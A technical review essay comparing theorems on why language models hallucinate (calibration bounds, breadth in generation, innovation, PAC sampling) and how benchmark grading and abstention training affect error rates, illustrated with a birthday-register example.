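Post-training may be able to teach a model to abstain, but assistants still state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, which is never less than the score for abstaining.

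On a test of all 1,000 birthdays in the register, a model that has learned 700 and abstains on the rest scores 700. A model that has learned the same 700 and guesses the rest scores 700.8 on average, so it ranks higher despite making about 299 errors.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its marking guide suggests that saying "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search fails, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining.

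They propose a penalty for wrong answers, with the rule stated in each question's instructions. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows this score for four levels of confidence. A model should answer where the number is positive and abstain where it is negative.

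| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Earlier tests of hallucination also penalised errors, but usually didn't tell the model how large the penalty was. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can be best in general under these conditions, because how often a model should abstain depends on the penalty. If the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, one model can be best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. They call this behavioural calibration, and an auditor could test for it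 by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. They also want the main benchmarks to include these penalties, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

The argument shows which strategy maximises a model's score, but not how strongly real training pushes models towards it. For arbitrary facts the push should be weak, since guessing 300 birthdays gains less than one point on average. The incentive is much larger when the model has a 40 per cent chance of being right. Right-or-wrong grading could still produce invented birthdays if a model learns to guess on such questions and then also guesses when it has almost no chance of being right, but the argument does not establish that this happens.

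### Measured effects of post-training

In experiments that reward abstention, models make fewer errors but usually also give fewer correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for two small models. Qwen-3-4B at first answered 67.5 per cent of questions correctly and responded "I don't know" to 7.3 per cent. After reinforcement learning with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it responded "I don't know" to 41.0 per cent and answered 10.3 per cent wrongly.

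As a share of all questions, including unanswered ones, errors fell from about 25 to 10 per cent and correct answers from 67.5 to about 49 per cent. The model became more selective, because the share of its answers that were right rose from about 73 to 83 per cent. But more than half of the additional abstentions replaced correct answers.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the grading. Under right-or-wrong grading, the trained model scores about 49 points per 100 questions, far below the original's 67.5. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, the trained model scores 38 and the original 42. With a penalty of 3, the trained model scores 18 and the original −8. The trained model scores higher only if the confidence threshold is above about 56 per cent.

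Granite-3.3-2B showed a similar pattern. When training combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, it abstained on 21 per cent of questions, compared with 6.6 per cent when it only had the option to abstain. Its accuracy fell from 44.8 to 39.0 per cent.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) found much less of a trade-off. It trained a three-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, rewarding it for abstaining on the unanswerable ones and explaining what was wrong with them. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the model abstained on 51.9 per cent of unanswerable questions and wrongly refused 17.3 per cent of answerable ones. During that stage, abstention on unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable ones both rose, while wrong refusals increased only slightly.

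This does not contradict the theorems, which predict a trade-off only where the model cannot tell valid outputs from errors. A model can learn to spot a fault that makes a question unanswerable. But a question about an obscure person's birthday has no such fault, so the model has to judge whether it has learned the date.

The evidence on calibration is harder to interpret. In his talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala pointed out that post-training reduced both hallucination and calibration in the results OpenAI reported for GPT-4, as the theory would suggest. In more recent tests, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that chat models were less well calibrated than base models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the loss of calibration to training that aims at accuracy without measuring calibration.

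But the chat models in those tests were overconfident, and overconfidence does not prevent errors. A model avoids the lower bound by saying uncertain things less often than its source does, whereas an overconfident model states them with too much certainty. The chat models' loss of calibration is therefore poor evidence that they traded calibration for fewer errors, as the theorem describes. They may have become less calibrated and more truthful for different reasons.

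Post-training can also bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. *CalibraRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward well-calibrated confidence in two models that answered questions using retrieved documents. Across three sets of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy before training ranged from 15 to 43 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and from 24 to 51 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Training reduced the average gap by 24.9 per cent for Llama and 35.1 per cent for Qwen. These figures cover only the questions the models chose to answer. A model could improve on this measure and still have a large δ, because δ also depends on how often it abstains.

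Further training does not always reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on facts new to the model initially lowered its hallucination rate but later raised it.

The models in the 2026 experiments have two to eight billion parameters, so the size of these effects may be quite different in the much larger systems most people use. The experiments also test the breadth theorem only indirectly. Correct answers lost to abstention roughly measure lost coverage, but the theorem concerns the whole range of valid strings a model can produce. A model could lose half of its ways of wording an answer, or stop mentioning whole subjects unprompted, and still get the same score on a fixed set of questions.

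## What each argument counts as valid and as an error

A test of abstention counts wrong answers to a fixed list of questions. None of the theorems measures quite that, and they differ in which outputs are invalid and what counts as failure. Kalai and Vempala chose an idealised world of clear-cut facts because researchers have no agreed definition of hallucination. Later groups idealised the world in other ways.

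| Argument | An output is valid if | Failure means | Must outputs be new? | What stays fixed as the data grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration bound (2023) | the source can produce the fact it states | the probability that one output states a falsehood | no | nothing: the bound applies at each sample size separately |
| Is-It-Valid bound (2025) | it lies in the valid part of a finite set of plausible strings | the probability that one output is erroneous | no | nothing: the bound applies to each model separately |
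| Breadth theorem (2024) | it lies in the target language, which is exactly what the source can produce | any invalid string in the support, or any unseen valid string missing from it | yes, but the theorem also holds without this rule | the language and the source |
| Generation in the limit (2024) | it lies in the target language, which the adversary eventually shows in full | errors that never stop | yes | the language and the order of examples |
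| Error frequency in that game (2026) | it lies in the target language | the limiting share of steps with an error | yes | the language and the order of examples |
| Diagonal argument (2024) | it matches the answer of a ground-truth function | at least one wrong answer in every training state | no | the ground-truth function |

### Validity without meaning

Validity doesn't depend on what a string means in any of these definitions. Each proof starts from a set of strings, or a function, and treats everything that disagrees with it as an error. Das and Srivastava describe the calibration framework as having no semantic notion of truth. The breadth theorem holds whether K is the set of true statements or the set of grammatical Finnish sentences. Kalavasis and colleagues describe K as capturing the facts of the world, but the proof doesn't use that interpretation.

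Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews, labelled about 900 of the generated texts themselves, and asked four language models whether each text was a review. A text could therefore count as valid even if the source had never contained it. For every judge, the share of texts that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But the judges were deciding whether a text could pass as a review, not whether its claims were true, so the experiment is only weak evidence about plausible falsehoods.

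### Outputs on which the definitions disagree

Suppose Mia's birthday is 1 April, but this fact never appears in the source. Under Kalai and Vempala's definition, a model that states this date hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues would count the same output as valid, because they require the source to be free of errors but not to include every valid string. In their model of arbitrary facts, the source may answer some questions only with "I don't know", and the correct answer still counts as valid.

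Of the calibration, Is-It-Valid and breadth arguments, only Is-It-Valid allows valid strings that the source never produces. This difference matters little for the calibration bound, since Kalai and Vempala say their results would still hold if they had chosen the facts separately from the source. Some other work also separates validity from what the source produces. In Wu and colleagues' example about rivers, the true statements about mountains never appear in the training text, and Kleinberg and Wei let the adversary withhold part of K.

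Kalai and colleagues define the reply "I don't know" as valid. Kalai and Vempala don't count it as a hallucination either, because in their framework a document that states no factoid expresses the empty factoid, which they count as a fact. By the same rule, a model that produced only gibberish would have a hallucination rate of zero. Under the breadth theorem, "I don't know" and gibberish are both errors unless K contains them. Under the diagonal argument, "I don't know" is wrong for any question that has a different correct answer.

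The papers differ on whether arithmetic mistakes count as hallucinations. Kalavasis and colleagues reserve the word for plausible false text of unclear origin, and write that neither "1 + 1 = 3" nor a falsehood copied from the training data qualifies. These exceptions don't appear in their theorem. If K contains only true sums, a generator that can output "1 + 1 = 3" is inconsistent. Kalai and Vempala leave sums out of their set of factoids and note that many people would call such mistakes reasoning errors. Kalai and colleagues include errors of every kind.

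Another common definition calls any output a hallucination if the training data do not support it. Kalai and colleagues point out that their bound also covers this definition, because error-free training data cannot support a false statement. The definition also counts lucky guesses as hallucinations, such as correctly guessing a birthday that was not in the training data. For arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate would therefore equal the innovation rate.

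### Probabilities over outputs and over training runs

Kalavasis and colleagues define generation error as the probability, over random training sets, that the resulting generator can output an invalid or already seen string. This is easy to mistake for a hallucination rate, which is the chance that a given output is false. If every training run produced a generator with a hallucination rate of one in a trillion, the generation error would still be 100 per cent.

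A low generation error guarantees a low hallucination rate on average, because a generator whose support contains no invalid string never hallucinates. The exponential learning curves for generation without breadth therefore also bound the average hallucination rate. But a generation error that stays high does not imply a high hallucination rate, because it is compatible with any rate above zero.

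The error frequency that Panigrahi and colleagues study need not match any single model's hallucination rate. For example, a learner that is certain to be wrong at every hundredth step and certain to be right at all others has an error frequency of 1 per cent.

### Five generators

Five simple generators show how much the criteria differ. The example is again the register of 1,000 people, whom the source mentions equally often, and a learner that has read 700 of their birthdays.

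- The memoriser repeats the 700 statements it has read.
- The smoothed memoriser does the same 99.9 per cent of the time and spreads the remaining 0.1 per cent evenly over all 365,000 possible statements.
- The uniform model gives every possible statement the same probability.
- The true source is the distribution that produced the training text.
- The narrow generator always states one true birthday that is not in the training text.

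| Generator | Hallucination rate | Miscalibration | Can it state a falsehood? | Can it state every unseen truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 0 | 30 points | no | no |
| Smoothed memoriser | 0.1% | 29.9 points | yes | yes |
| Uniform model | 99.7% | 0 | yes | yes |
| True source | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| Narrow generator | 0 | 99.9 points | no | no |

Kalai and Vempala's measure of miscalibration and the δ of Kalai and colleagues give the same values for all five. Both accept the uniform model and reject the memoriser and the narrow generator. The breadth theorem asks for a generator that can state every unseen truth and no falsehood, and only the true source can do that. (If the rules forbid repeats, it has to discard statements from the training text and draw again.)

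In generation in the limit, the narrow generator passes and the memoriser fails, because only the narrow generator produces anything new. The true source would also pass if it discarded repeats. The diagonal argument is about answering questions, so each generator has to be recast as a program that answers them. The true source becomes a program that computes the ground truth, and it passes. The memoriser becomes one that answers only the questions in its training data, and the narrow generator becomes one that answers only a few safe questions. Both fail on every other question.

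A learner could find the narrow generator in this register only by luck. Das and Srivastava prove a general result like this for worlds where every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If such a world has at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, a model that gives any probability to an unseen statement has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of having a hallucination rate above zero. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can find safe new strings because it has a list of candidate languages, which a learner of the arbitrary register lacks.

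### No minimum hallucination rate from breadth

The smoothed memoriser also shows that the breadth theorem does not imply a minimum hallucination rate. The following derivation is not in any of the papers, but it uses only their definitions.

The theorem requires an infinite language, and nobody can spread probability evenly over infinitely many strings. A model can still give every string some probability. List all possible strings in some order, and let *q* be the distribution that gives the first string probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. After *n* training examples, let the generator repeat a random example with probability 1 − 1/*n* and draw from *q* with probability 1/*n*:

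$$G_n(x)=\left(1-\frac1n\right)r_n(x)+\frac1n\,q(x),$$

where *r*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*) is the share of the training examples equal to *x*. The support contains every string, so the generator has breadth for every possible K, at every sample size. The training examples are all valid, so it can err only when it draws from *q*, and

$$G_n(\text{outside }K)=\frac{q(\text{outside }K)}{n}\le\frac1n.$$

After a million examples, the generator covers the whole language and has an error rate of at most one in a million. Replacing 1/*n* with 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> would make errors even rarer. Full coverage with so few errors is consistent with the breadth theorem, because the generator also gives every invalid string some probability.

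The same construction bears on an open problem posed by Kalavasis and colleagues: how much of the source's probability must a generator miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate? If missing a string means giving it probability zero, a generator allowed any hallucination rate above zero need not miss any. The problem is interesting only under a stricter definition of coverage that accounts for how much probability a string receives.

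Training loss does reflect this. In the register, smoothing reduces the memoriser's KL divergence from the source from infinity to about 5.2 bits per statement. The model from the Is-It-Valid example that knows 700 birthdays and guesses the rest has a divergence of only 2.6 bits, but 29.9 per cent of its outputs are hallucinations. Breadth is a condition on support, so it rules out only the infinite divergence and does not capture how reducing the loss further pushes a model towards guessing.

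### Errors among new outputs

The smoothed memoriser's low hallucination rate comes almost entirely from repeating training examples. It draws all its new outputs from *q*, and the share of errors among them need not fall as the training data grow.

Suppose K is the set of even numbers and the list of all strings is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two thirds of the draws from *q* are odd. Once 2, 4 and 6 have appeared in the training data, they no longer count as new, and odd numbers make up 99.2 per cent of the remaining probability in *q*. As more even numbers appear, the share of errors among new outputs approaches 100 per cent, while the overall hallucination rate approaches zero. The same happens for any K that leaves out at least one string, because the training data eventually include each valid string but never an invalid one.

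A generator can obey the ban on repeats by resampling until something new appears. This changes nothing important for a generator without errors. For the smoothed memoriser, it preserves breadth but can raise the hallucination rate from 1/*n* to nearly one, which complicates the remark by Kalavasis and colleagues that the ban makes no difference to generation with breadth.

A better learner can avoid this when it has a countable list of candidates. With probability 1 − 1/*n*, it outputs a new string chosen by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm. Otherwise, it draws from *q* until it gets a string it has not seen. All its outputs are new and its support contains every unseen string. By the exponential rate that Kalavasis and colleagues proved, the algorithm errs with probability at most *Ce*<sup>−*cn*</sup> after *n* random examples. Averaged over training sets, the hallucination rate is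 therefore at most

$$\frac1n+Ce^{-cn},$$

which tends to zero. (This too is a new derivation from published results.) Even with a ban on repeats, then, the breadth theorem gives no minimum hallucination rate.

Arbitrary facts do force a high share of errors among new outputs. In worlds where all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, Das and Srivastava prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share is at least

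$$1-\frac{M}{\delta\,|U|},$$

where *M* is the largest possible number of facts, |*U*| is the number of unseen statements and δ is a chosen failure probability. With at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, at least 90 per cent of a model's new outputs are false, at 99 per cent confidence. The sample size does not appear in this bound. A model can reduce its overall hallucination rate by producing fewer new statements, but it cannot make the ones it does produce much more reliable.

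### The order of limits

The breadth theorem fixes a source and then lets the number of examples grow without limit. Under those conditions, the calibration bound fades away. The expected missing mass after *n* examples is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)^n,$$

which tends to zero for every source over a countable set of strings. The reason is the one behind the memorising model of Suzuki and colleagues: a large enough sample very probably contains every string outside a set of negligible total probability. The monofact rate estimates the missing mass ever more accurately, so it tends to zero as well, and the guaranteed hallucination rate goes with it.

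A memoriser that repeats random training examples never errs, and its miscalibration approaches zero as the sample grows because its distribution converges to the source. Yet it lacks breadth at every sample size, because infinitely many strings in an infinite language have still not appeared. The total probability of these strings becomes negligible, but breadth depends only on whether the generator can produce them.

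The calibration bound applies at each sample size separately, so the source can change as the sample grows. For a fixed register of a million people whom the source is equally likely to mention, the missing mass is about 37 per cent after a million statements, 5 per cent after three million and 0.005 per cent after ten million. But if the register grows so that it always has as many people as the training text has statements, the missing mass stays at about 37 per cent.

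Which description fits real text better depends on how quickly new facts appear as a collection grows. Kalai and Vempala remark that a constant fraction of items often occurs only once, even as collections grow. This does not settle the question because theirs is a fraction of distinct items, while the monofact rate is a fraction of all observations.

The share of different facts that appear only once can stay the same while the monofact rate, the share of statements whose fact appears only once, falls. Suppose the *i*-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*². A million statements would contain about 1,380 different facts, half of them appearing once, so the monofact rate would be about 0.07 per cent. A hundred million statements would contain about 13,800 different facts, and half would still appear once, but the monofact rate would be 0.007 per cent.

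For other sources, the missing mass falls so slowly that the limit has little practical use. If the frequencies are proportional to 1/*i*<sup>1.1</sup>, a thousand times as much text cuts the missing mass by slightly less than half.

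## Whether the results support or contradict one another

The arguments define validity and failure differently, so an apparent conflict or agreement between two theorems may not be real. The researchers mostly treat their results as complementary. Kalavasis and colleagues write that Kalai and Vempala prove a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models under assumptions about the source, while their own goal is to determine whether a model can achieve breadth without hallucinating. This comparison is fair, but their summary of the earlier bound omits the penalty for sparsity, which is 82 percentage points for birthdays.

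Kalai and colleagues cite the work on breadth as closely related. They summarise it as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either hallucinate or suffer mode collapse. This is stronger than the breadth theorem, which applies only to learners that must succeed on every language in a non-identifiable collection. For example, the learner that leaves out the smallest unseen integer generalises and fails on only one language in its collection.

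"Hallucinate" in the summary also has to cover errors of negligible probability. The condition about generalising is unnecessary, because a model that only repeats its training data lacks breadth too. The summary credits the trade-off partly to Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who had left it as an open question. None of this affects the proofs of Kalai and colleagues, which do not use the breadth theorem.

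*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) draws a similar connection. It requires timely breadth in generation in the limit and finds strong impossibility results for learners that must stop making errors. It argues that hallucination makes breadth possible and that learners can minimise it but not eliminate it, and it describes the statistical work on hallucination as consistent with this view. The resemblance is partial, because guesses about arbitrary facts such as birthdays are nearly all false and so add very little breadth.

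### The innovation theorem

The most direct conflict seems to be between Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem and a later one by Das and Srivastava. Das and Srivastava prove that a model almost certainly hallucinates if its innovation, the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data, is above zero. Yet Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner outputs new strings forever and eventually stops making errors.

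Das and Srivastava work in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They assume that the source can produce at most *M* facts and that the facts are regular, so all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If *U* is the set of unseen statements, at most *M* of them are true, so each is true with probability at most *M*/|*U*|. A model that innovates gives some probability to at least one unseen statement, which is probably false. Therefore

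$$\Pr\big[g(H)>0\big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{M}{|U|},$$

where *g*(*H*) is the model's hallucination rate.

The reverse implication, that every model that hallucinates also innovates, requires only error-free training data, because a false statement cannot have appeared in such data. Das and Srivastava therefore call innovation "an almost characterization of hallucination".

A rate above zero could still be tiny, so they also prove two lower bounds on it. One, described in the previous section, guarantees that nearly all of a model's new outputs are false, but only at moderate confidence levels. The other holds with the same probability as the theorem above:

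$$g(H)\;\ge\;\frac{g(U)}{M+1}.$$

The proof considers two kinds of model. In the first, no unseen statement receives more than a share 1/(*M* + 1) of the innovation. At most *M* unseen statements are true, so together they receive at most *M*/(*M* + 1), and false statements receive at least 1/(*M* + 1). In the second, some unseen statement receives more than 1/(*M* + 1). That statement is false with probability at least 1 − *M*/|*U*|, and if it is false, its share alone satisfies the bound.

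With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, this bound guarantees with 99.9 per cent confidence only that about one new output in a thousand is false. The first bound guarantees with 99 per cent confidence that 90 per cent of new outputs are false. No bound could guarantee any errors with much more than 99.9 per cent confidence, because a model whose new outputs are all the same unseen statement may have up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being right.

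To connect innovation to calibration, Das and Srivastava prove that

$$g(U)\;\ge\;\frac{p(U)}{M+1}-\text{miscalibration},$$

where *p*(*U*) is the missing mass. The division by *M* + 1 covers an extreme case in which one unseen statement has nearly all the source probability of its group, and a calibrated model shares that probability with many seen statements. The result is very loose. If the missing mass is 30 per cent and there are 1,000 facts, it guarantees an innovation of only 0.03 per cent. But it needs no assumption about how often unseen facts occur. Without that assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound would say nothing in this example once the training set had more than about 1,000 documents.

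Das and Srivastava also tested n-gram models on 10,000 invented records, each with a person's name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. Every generated record that was absent from the training data was false, so the innovation and hallucination rates were identical. They concede that one might have expected this, since the records have so little structure.

### Arbitrary dates and rules

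The two theorems differ in whether they assume that facts are regular. In the rule version of the birthday world, person *n* has a birthday on day *an* + *b*, with the count starting again after day 365. Suppose the register ends at person 1,000 and a learner has read only that person 7 was born on 1 April. The learner can state without risk of error that persons 372 and 737 were also born on 1 April, because their numbers exceed 7 by multiples of 365.

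This world has 1,000 facts among 365,000 statements, so facts are as rare as in the arbitrary version. A model that states person 372's birthday never hallucinates here, but it would do so with a probability of at least 99.7 per cent if the unseen statements were all equally likely to be true. Both worlds are finite and sparse, so the innovation theorem fails here only because the learner can tell which unseen statements are true.

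In the arbitrary version, regular facts are a good approximation. After a learner has read 700 birthdays, a date for one of the other 300 people is right with probability 1/365. This is about 3.3 times the average for all unseen statements, which include dates the learner can rule out for the 700 people whose birthdays it has read. Das and Srivastava allow for such differences by multiplying *M*/|*U*| by this ratio of 3.3. Their theorem then implies that a model that innovates has at least a 99.1 per cent chance of hallucinating. A direct calculation raises this lower bound to 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

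In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, the same distinction depends on the number of candidate languages. Errors eventually stop on an endless register that follows the rule, because the register has only finitely many possible versions. If every assignment of dates is possible, there are uncountably many versions and errors may never stop. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that only an uncountable collection of languages can force errors to continue forever.

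A countable list does not guarantee that errors will stop soon. Suppose the first *N* people on an endless register have arbitrary birthdays, everyone after them was born on 1 January, and the learner does not know *N*. A finite list of dates describes each such register, so there are countably many of them. If the adversary shows people in order, a learner that always names 1 January for the next person will eventually stop making errors. But if *N* is a billion and the early dates are random, it will be wrong about 99.7 per cent of the time for the first billion steps. The innovation theorem's prediction is accurate for those steps, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee applies only afterwards.

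Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates, because under their assumptions more data never reveals which unseen statements are true. They also suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination without ending innovation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner needs no feedback, because it has a list of candidates.

Countability does not explain every disagreement between the results. Xu and colleagues' diagonal argument needs only a countable collection of possible truths, because every truth in its construction is computable and there are only countably many programs. Kalavasis and colleagues consider the argument much easier to prove than their own theorem, and they attribute this to its allowing an uncountable collection. The obstacle in the diagonal argument is that no program can list exactly those programs that answer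 every question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give their learner access to the list of candidates, so their theorem does not conflict with the diagonal argument.

### Calibration as a form of coverage

Calibration and breadth both require a model to produce more than a few safe strings. Exact calibration also implies full coverage, which Das and Srivastava use in one of their proofs. A calibrated model gives each statement the average source probability of its group. If the source can produce a statement, this average is above zero, so the model can produce it too.

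The converse fails, because the smoothed memoriser from the previous section can produce every true statement but has a miscalibration of 29.9 percentage points.

A small change to the definition of δ shows how the two requirements are related. (This derivation and the next one are not in the papers, but they use only published definitions and results.) Kalai and colleagues compare the model with the source on the strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where *E* is the set of erroneous strings. If the threshold is zero instead, these strings are the model's whole support, which the model produces with probability one. The comparison becomes

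$$\delta_0 = 1-p(\operatorname{supp}\hat p),$$

which is the probability that the source produces a string the model cannot. It is zero exactly when the model can produce everything the source can. Breadth, counting the training examples as covered, is therefore calibration at a threshold of zero. The smoothed memoriser is perfectly calibrated at that threshold and badly calibrated at 1/364,000, the threshold for the register of 1,000 people.

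At the higher threshold, a small δ implies high coverage if the model makes no errors. Let *A* be the set of strings above the threshold. An error-free model gives all its probability to valid strings. Those below the threshold number at most |*K*|, and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the model gives *A* a probability of at least 1 − |*K*|/|*E*|. The source's probability of *A* differs from this by at most δ in the unfavourable direction:

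$$p(A)\;\ge\;1-\frac{|K|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Kalai and colleagues write that a model that does not err must have a large δ, but they omit an exception that the inequality allows, which is a model that covers nearly all of the source's probability. For the register of 1,000 people, an error-free model with a δ of one percentage point must have learned at least 988 birthdays.

This resembles the trade-off in the breadth theorem, but it cannot replace that theorem's proof. In an infinite language, a model can cover 99.99 per cent of the source's probability and still omit infinitely many valid strings. Exact calibration would rule out such omissions. But no learner can achieve it for every source over an infinite language, because the learner would have to match some of the source's probabilities exactly from a finite sample.

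### Generators as judges of validity

Although neither theorem follows from the other, their proofs have the same structure. Each proof turns a good generator into a procedure for deciding whether strings are valid, then uses the difficulty of deciding validity to show that the generator cannot be that good. Neither paper makes this comparison.

| | Breadth theorem | Is-It-Valid bound |
|---|---|---|
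| The judge accepts a string if | the generator can output it or it is a training example | the generator gives it a probability above 1/\|*E*\| |
| The judge is good if the generator has | no invalid strings and no omissions | a low hallucination rate and a small δ |
| Judging is hard because | valid examples may never rule out a language that is too large | the sample lacks the facts, the model is too simple or the computation is too long |
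| The judge must be right about | every string, eventually | most strings drawn from the test |
| Amount of data | unlimited | any fixed amount |

A task that is hard for one judge need not be hard for the other. A judge that accepts only strings from the training data errs only on valid strings it has not seen. For a fixed source, the total probability of those strings tends to zero as the data grow, and so does the judge's misclassification rate, even if the collection is not identifiable. Conversely, the register of 1,000 people has finitely many possible versions, so the collection is identifiable, but a judge that has seen only 700 of the birthdays and rejects everything else still misjudges 15 per cent of the test.

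The comparison also explains another apparent contradiction. Kalai and colleagues argue that generating valid outputs is in some sense harder than judging validity, because a generator must implicitly judge every candidate output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's results suggest the opposite, since a learner can generate from regular languages it cannot identify.

The results differ in how much the generator has to cover. A generator's inability to produce a string shows that the string is invalid only if the generator covers all of K. In the Is-It-Valid bound, gaps in coverage make δ large, and the reduction from judging to generating is useful only if δ is small. The breadth theorem also requires full coverage. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner has to meet neither condition, so it can generate valid strings without being able to judge whether other strings are valid.

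### Closeness to the source

A common way to combine these demands is to require a model whose whole distribution is close to the source. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies when a learner can find such a model from a stated number of examples. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning requires the learner to come close to the right answer with high probability.

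In this setting, strings are sequences of *n* bits, so there are finitely many. The learner knows a class of candidate languages that contains K, and it receives independent examples drawn uniformly from K. It must, with high probability, output a sampler whose total variation distance from the uniform distribution over K is at most ε. The distance is measured with the training data fixed, so a model that can only repeat 1,000 memorised strings out of a million valid ones is at a distance of at least 99.9 per cent.

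Since the source never produces an invalid string, the sampler's hallucination rate is at most ε. The valid strings that the sampler cannot produce have a total source probability of at most ε, and because the source is uniform, they make up at most a fraction ε of K. At any threshold, δ is also at most ε. So is Kalai and Vempala's miscalibration, because averaging probabilities within groups cannot increase the distance.

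The reverse holds if the sampler also gives equal probability to every string in its support, because its distance from the uniform source is then exactly the larger of its hallucination rate and the share of K that it omits. Otherwise, both can be low while the sampler is still far from the source, as with the smoothed memoriser.

Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis prove that, if computing time is no object, the number of examples needed is at most of order

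$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of candidates. This guarantee holds with 99 per cent probability. Wu and colleagues found a similar sample size for sources that need not be uniform, but they did not require the model to be close to the source.

The learner chooses the smallest candidate that contains all its examples and samples from it uniformly. With enough examples, any candidate that contains them all very probably also contains all but a fraction ε of K. The chosen candidate is no larger than K, because K also contains all the examples. So at least a fraction 1 − ε of the chosen candidate's strings must be valid.

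Suppose that a register ends at some person numbered up to one million, and that a learner knows the rule for birthdays but not where the register ends. The learner can avoid guesses that are too large, the problem that defeats learners in Gold's game, by choosing the smallest candidate that fits the examples, which ends at the highest-numbered person seen so far. A sampler based on this candidate never errs, and after 500 examples there is a more than 99 per cent chance that it omits less than 1 per cent of the register. In Gold's version, where the register may also be endless, no learner can identify every candidate.

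The assumption of a uniform source matters here. If the source mentioned people in the second half of the register only once in a trillion statements, the same learner would almost certainly omit half of the valid statements after 500 examples, but it would still cover nearly all of the source's probability. The theorem does not apply to such a source, to infinite languages, or to training text that contains errors.

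Arbitrary facts remain expensive even under these favourable assumptions. For a register with arbitrary birthdays, the VC dimension equals the number of people, so the sample size in the theorem grows with the register. If a source mentions a million people equally often, 37 per cent of its probability will still be on unseen people after a million statements. Whether a sampler omits these people or guesses their birthdays, its average distance from the source over the possible assignments of dates will be about 37 per cent. (This too is a new calculation from the published definitions.)

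Choosing the smallest candidate can take exponential time, so Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis also look for efficient methods. In one of these, the learner creates its own negative examples. It starts with any candidate that contains the training examples. If this candidate is far larger than K, nearly all random strings from it will be invalid, so the learner labels a batch of them as errors. It then finds a second candidate that contains the training examples but none of that batch, and keeps only the strings that belong to both candidates. The learner repeats this, and with high probability each round at least halves the set, until it is not much larger than K. A further step removes most of the remaining errors.

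This method requires efficient ways to find suitable candidates and to count and sample the strings that several candidates share. Under a cryptographic assumption, some classes have no efficient learner, even though it is easy to find a candidate that fits the examples and to count or sample the strings of any single candidate. So a learner with limited computing time may fail to produce a good model even when the sample contains enough information for one.

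### Which implications hold

The table lists the main logical connections between the frameworks.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An exactly calibrated model can produce everything its source can | proved |
| A model with no errors and a small δ covers nearly all of the source's probability, if errors greatly outnumber valid strings | proved |
| A model close to its source in total variation has few errors, little miscalibration and high coverage by probability | proved |
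| If a learner achieves consistency and breadth for every language in a countable collection, the collection is identifiable | proved |
| A model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates | proved for sparse worlds with regular facts; false in general |
| A model with breadth is well calibrated | false |
| Breadth requires a minimum hallucination rate | false |
| If a collection is not identifiable, judges must have a high misclassification rate | false |
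| A single theorem implies both the calibration bounds and the breadth theorem | not shown |

A theorem that covered both would have to account for the sample size and measure coverage by probability, not only by support. It might determine how much of the source's probability a learner must miss at a given sample size and hallucination rate. This amount is close to the whole missing mass for arbitrary birthdays, and zero after two neighbouring examples for the simple birthday rule. None of these papers determines it for collections between these extremes, where only some unseen facts are predictable.

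A learner could avoid errors by generating only strings that belong to every candidate that fits its examples, but this may leave it with very little of K. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis leave for future work the related question of how much of K such a learner can cover from a given number of examples.
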